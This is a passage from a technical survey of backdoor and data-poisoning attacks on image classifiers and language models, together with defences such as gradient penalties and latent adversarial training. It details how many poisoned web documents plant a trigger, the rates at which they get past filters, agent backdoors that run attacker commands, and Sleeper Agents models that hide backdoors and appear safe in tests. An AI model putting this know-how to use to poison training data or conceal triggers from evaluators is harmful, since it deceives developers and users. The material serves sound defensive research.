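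*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises a related idea, proving that filtering out backdoored examples and learning a classifier that resists every allowed trigger are nearly equivalent in the statistical sense. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports an experiment in which 5 per cent of the training data carried a backdoor. The attack always succeeded after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's training error was 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without poison. The increase equals the poisoned share, which suggests that the network did not fit the poisoned examples.

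On CIFAR-10, the inequality is much less useful because even good models fail on about half the images under attack. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, an attack whose trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training made three networks more robust to evasion attacks but did not lower Grond's success rate.

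### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a close relative of adversarial training that is easier to analyse. The learner adds a penalty to the training loss:

average loss + (κ/2) × average of ‖∇ₓ loss‖².

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the loss changes when the input changes. The highest loss within a small Euclidean distance ε of an input is approximately the loss at the input plus ε‖∇ₓ loss‖. Adversarial training therefore penalises the length of this gradient, while Granziol penalises its square.

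The theory uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to each training example and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker plants m nearly identical mislabelled examples among n. If a triggered test input has similarity a to these examples, and they have similarity b to one another, the attack moves the input's score towards the attacker's label by

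am / (nλ + bm),

where λ is the ridge penalty. With a = b = 1 and nλ = 10, ten planted examples move the score by 0.5 and 90 move it by 0.9.

Granziol notes that for a linear model, the gradient penalty amounts to a larger λ. If the penalty raises nλ from 10 to 40, ten planted examples move the score by only 0.2. But a larger λ also shrinks the response to genuine patterns. Granziol proves that for general kernels, increasing κ always lowers the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how flexibly the model can fit data, and raises the training error.

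According to another theorem, the penalty makes the model's sensitivity in directions such as the trigger's decay exponentially during training. The proof covers only the part of each update that comes from the penalty. The ordinary loss can increase sensitivity again while the model fits the poisons, so this theorem is weaker support for the defence than the result about fitting capacity.

The experiments use a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next table shows runs with random crops and flips and an L-shaped trigger on 2 per cent of the images.

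| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

The strongest penalty almost eliminates the backdoor after 90 passes, but accuracy is about 6 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovers 4 of those points but also brings back most of the backdoor. Granziol sees evidence that longer training improves the trade-off, but the improvement in these runs is small, since the strongest penalty with 450 passes gives almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle penalty with 90.

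Two differences help reconcile Granziol's result with the finding it appears to contradict, that of Weng and colleagues that robust training helps backdoors. First, the kernel model leaves out the process that caused the harm in the logistic example. It assumes that the planted examples dominate the score of a triggered input, so it cannot show what happens when a defence removes the clean evidence against the trigger. Second, the defences differ in strength. The penalty that worked was strong enough to reduce accuracy noticeably, and Gao and colleagues found that patch backdoors disappeared only at a budget that greatly reduced accuracy.

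The labels may also matter. Weng and colleagues put their sticker on correctly labelled images, where it agrees with every other strong feature. Granziol's theory concerns mislabelled images, where the trigger must override the features of the true class. Labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found that a small per-pixel budget failed against mislabelled patches too. Applying Granziol's penalty to correctly labelled patches over a wide range of κ would show whether attack success rises and then falls, as it did with the budgets Gao and colleagues tried.

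## Poisoned documents in language model training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, most of them from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so a poisoner can easily add documents but can rarely edit other people's. Whole documents lie even further outside any useful perturbation ball than the patch triggers that attackers put on images.

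Suppose the distance between two passages is the number of tokens that differ, and an attacker adds a document of 500 random tokens to a million clean documents of the same length. Any matching between the clean and poisoned corpora must pair some ordinary text with the random document, and the two will differ in nearly all 500 tokens. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is therefore about 500, however many clean documents there are. A ball of that radius around the clean corpus also contains corpora entirely of random tokens, so a learner that optimised for the worst case in that ball would learn nothing.

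The average move is only about 0.0005 tokens per document because so few documents change. It is simpler to limit the number of documents the attacker adds, or their share of the corpus. For a single corpus, the two limits are interchangeable. They differ once the corpus grows, because an attacker who needs a fixed share must write ten times as many documents for a corpus ten times as large.

### About 250 documents

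Earlier research on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption in a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training data contained far more clean text.

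The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document starts with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure success, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a rise of more than 50 means the text has noticeably degraded.

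Adding 100 poisoned documents did not work at any model size, but adding 250 worked at all four. The last column of the table gives approximate values from late in training, taken from charts published by Anthropic.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
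| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

It appears from the charts that the number of poisoned documents required did not increase between the smallest and largest models. The backdoor appeared after the 600-million-parameter models had seen about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and after the two largest had seen 100 to 125. Testing only three counts (100, 250 and 500) could otherwise have missed even a more than twofold increase.

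The larger models in this table were also trained on more data, so their greater efficiency at learning from few examples could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues partly separated the effects of model size and data volume by training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. The number of poisoned documents needed changed little.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment that resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. For poisoning rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch, perhaps because it then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

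The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Why dilution protects some things and not others

A simple counting model may explain why extra clean data helps so little. In this model, a learner predicts what follows the trigger using only documents that contain it. If no clean documents contain the trigger, all the relevant data is poisoned, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Real models also generalise from text without the trigger, which may be why 100 poisoned documents were too few.

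The fraction of poisoned data that ordinary training can withstand shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, which is a problem for any guarantee stated as a fixed fraction of the data. A guarantee against backdoors for an attacker who controls 0.001 per cent of the tokens would be false for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, because the 250 documents that backdoor them contain far less than that share of the tokens. Guarantees stated as a number of examples, such as those from voting among separately trained models, avoid this problem, but withstanding 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 models.

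A bound on the average training loss can hold without giving any information about the backdoor. In the largest model's corpus, about 1.6 tokens in every million are poisoned. A model can limit its loss on any token by giving every token in the vocabulary a tiny minimum probability. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens and these minimum probabilities add up to 1.6 in a million, the loss on a poisoned token is at most about 25.5, and the loss on clean text barely rises. The poison then raises the average loss by less than 0.00005. The robust and poisoning values of the training loss are therefore almost equal, but only because both are almost equal to the clean loss.

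The fraction of poisoned documents does matter to an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cqᵃ, where q is the poisoned fraction, and C and a varied with model size and training time.

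In a smooth problem with a well-defined best fit, the exponent a would normally be 2. The poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to q, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage is proportional to q². Halder and colleagues observed exponents that were not whole numbers. They prove that such exponents can arise when rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information and the learner limits how much any example can count. Raising that limit preserves more of the information but gives the poison more influence. They offer this explanation only as a hypothesis about language models. Whatever the explanation, if the exponent is positive, adding enough clean data makes the general damage negligible.

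### Filtering and later training

Souly and colleagues inserted their documents directly into the training data and did not test whether the backdoors survived the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

An outsider first has to get the documents through a developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often comments posted on public web pages would get through. About 3.4 per cent of the crawled pages sampled had comment sections, 71.9 per cent of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13 per cent chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250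 documents. The estimate covers one open filtering pipeline and assumes that websites would not block the comments.

Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poisons but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of false claims. The gibberish attack that worked with 250 documents may therefore be one of the easier ones to remove.

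They also tested poison that promotes one company over a competitor and needs no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, it made a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters favour the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5 per cent. After clean fine-tuning, the model favoured that company only 2.6 percentage points more often than an unpoisoned model did. The difference was 7.4 points for a model with 65 million parameters, so the larger model lost more of the effect.

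Backdoors in agents, which act on a computer instead of only writing text, showed the opposite trend. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus so that a trigger would make the finished agent run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived three stages of clean training after pretraining. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, it fired at least once in 32 attempts on 13 per cent of prompts for the smallest model and 93 per cent for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. This may be because a preference affects responses to ordinary prompts, where clean fine-tuning can correct it, while clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger.

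The number of documents mattered much more here. With the weaker trigger, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20 to 1.4 per cent, even though 2,500 is ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish. Each setting had only one training run. All the models used the same amount of data, so the result doesn't show whether the required number stays constant as a corpus grows. It does suggest that 250 documents would not be enough to plant every kind of behaviour reliably.

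### Adversarial training with prompts

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This is the usual advantage of moving second, but it helps much less when the defender doesn't know what to look for.

Adversarial training for a language model normally means searching, manually or automatically, for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and training the model to respond properly to them. This is still a min-max problem, with the inner maximum taken over prompts. But because tokens are discrete, the developer can't move a prompt by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss most.

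A developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it this way. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁶ possible five-token triggers. Getting close to the trigger may not help much, since Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor in their poisoned models. If a backdoored model already responds well to every prompt in the search, its loss on those prompts is low and further training changes it little.

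In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave harmfully when a trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this backdoor could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they appeared safe in tests while the backdoor remained. The experiments tested how hard a backdoor is to remove, and they don't show that an outsider could plant the same one through web pages.

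### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation inside the model, where the data are continuous. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a model into early layers f, which turn an input x into a list of numbers called activations, and later layers g, which turn those into an output. If y is the desired output, the training problem is

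min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ].

Ordinary adversarial training would use g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) instead. The developer can again define a norm ball and search it with gradient steps, as Mądry and colleagues did for images.

A short argument, which Casper and colleagues don't make, shows why this could work against an unknown trigger. Let x′ be the prompt x with the trigger added, and suppose both should receive the response y. If f(x′) lies within ε of f(x), then

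ℓ( g(f(x′)), y ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( g(f(x) + δ), y ).

A low loss on the right therefore rules out the backdoor on that prompt, even though nobody has found the trigger. Tao and colleagues use similar reasoning in their defence against delusive attacks.

But their theorem assumed a known budget, and here nobody knows how far a trigger moves the activations. Adding a trigger also changes the number of tokens, so the activations with and without it may not line up. A larger ε is more likely to cover the trigger, but it also covers activations that no real prompt can produce, and training against those may reduce the model's accuracy. Swapping the min and the max doesn't turn this into data poisoning either, because a poisoner chooses documents, and the activations those documents produce change as the model trains.

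Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models and then trained them further on clean data. For a text classifier, latent adversarial training scored only 1.0 per cent better than adversarial training on word embeddings, on a measure that combines backdoor removal with performance on clean data. In a model that generates text, some settings of each method made a backdoor stronger.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got much better results by choosing perturbations that push the model towards a specific kind of bad response. They tested this on five models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The defender didn't know the triggers and had only a separate collection of harmful text as a guide to the bad behaviour.

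The underlying training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two responses. The adversary perturbed four layers to lower the DPO loss with the two labels swapped. This is a true min-max problem because the DPO loss depends only on how strongly the model favours the good response over the bad one, so lowering the swapped loss is the same as raising the original. In general, a targeted adversary optimises a different loss from the learner, and the result isn't a true min-max problem.

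The table shows safety scores from a reward model for four of the five models. Higher scores are better, and the first three columns are for prompts with the trigger.

| Model | Before the defence | DPO | DPO with latent perturbations | Same defence, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| 2 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| 3 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| 4 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

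On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. With approximate guesses at the trigger, DPO scored −12.74, and adding latent perturbations raised the score to 2.43. The perturbations lowered performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

The improvement over DPO is large, but scores with the trigger are still 1.1 to 3.9 points below those without it, so the backdoors may not be completely gone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues had raised. That claim goes beyond their experiment, which used different backdoors with fixed keywords and only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the method hard to tune.

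*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how latent adversarial training changes a model's refusals, but does not test whether it removes backdoors. Two projects from 2026 investigate whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting a known one and then training it away. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) measures whether the removal carries over to other triggers, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies the original backdoor as erased, persistent, partly weakened or rerouted.

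### Campaigns to poison scraped text

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began giving website owners links to poisoned data for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The data include code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's organisers regard AI systems as a threat to humanity and want to damage them, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

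In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found defects in 66.5 per cent of the project's code samples, yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, close to the 95.0 per cent for real code. The filters check form and don't test whether the code is correct.

They also traced the output of Poison Fountain and of crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from three known sources in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released training set.

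Comparing 564 with 250 is misleading because the 250 documents in the experiment all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain spreads varied errors to make models worse in general. For that goal, the fraction of the data that is poisoned matters, and a few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of a web-scale corpus. A much larger campaign could do more, but the evidence so far shows only that the material gets into data sets, not that it has harmed a trained model.

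Some widely reported successful poisoning attempts probably didn't involve training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a journalist's account of publishing a false article about his hot-dog-eating talent and seeing leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a misinformation group led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A day is too short to retrain and release a model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the article through live web search, and the search summary probably picked up the false claim the same way. An attack through web search changes the inputs to a trained model, so it is closer to evasion than to data poisoning.
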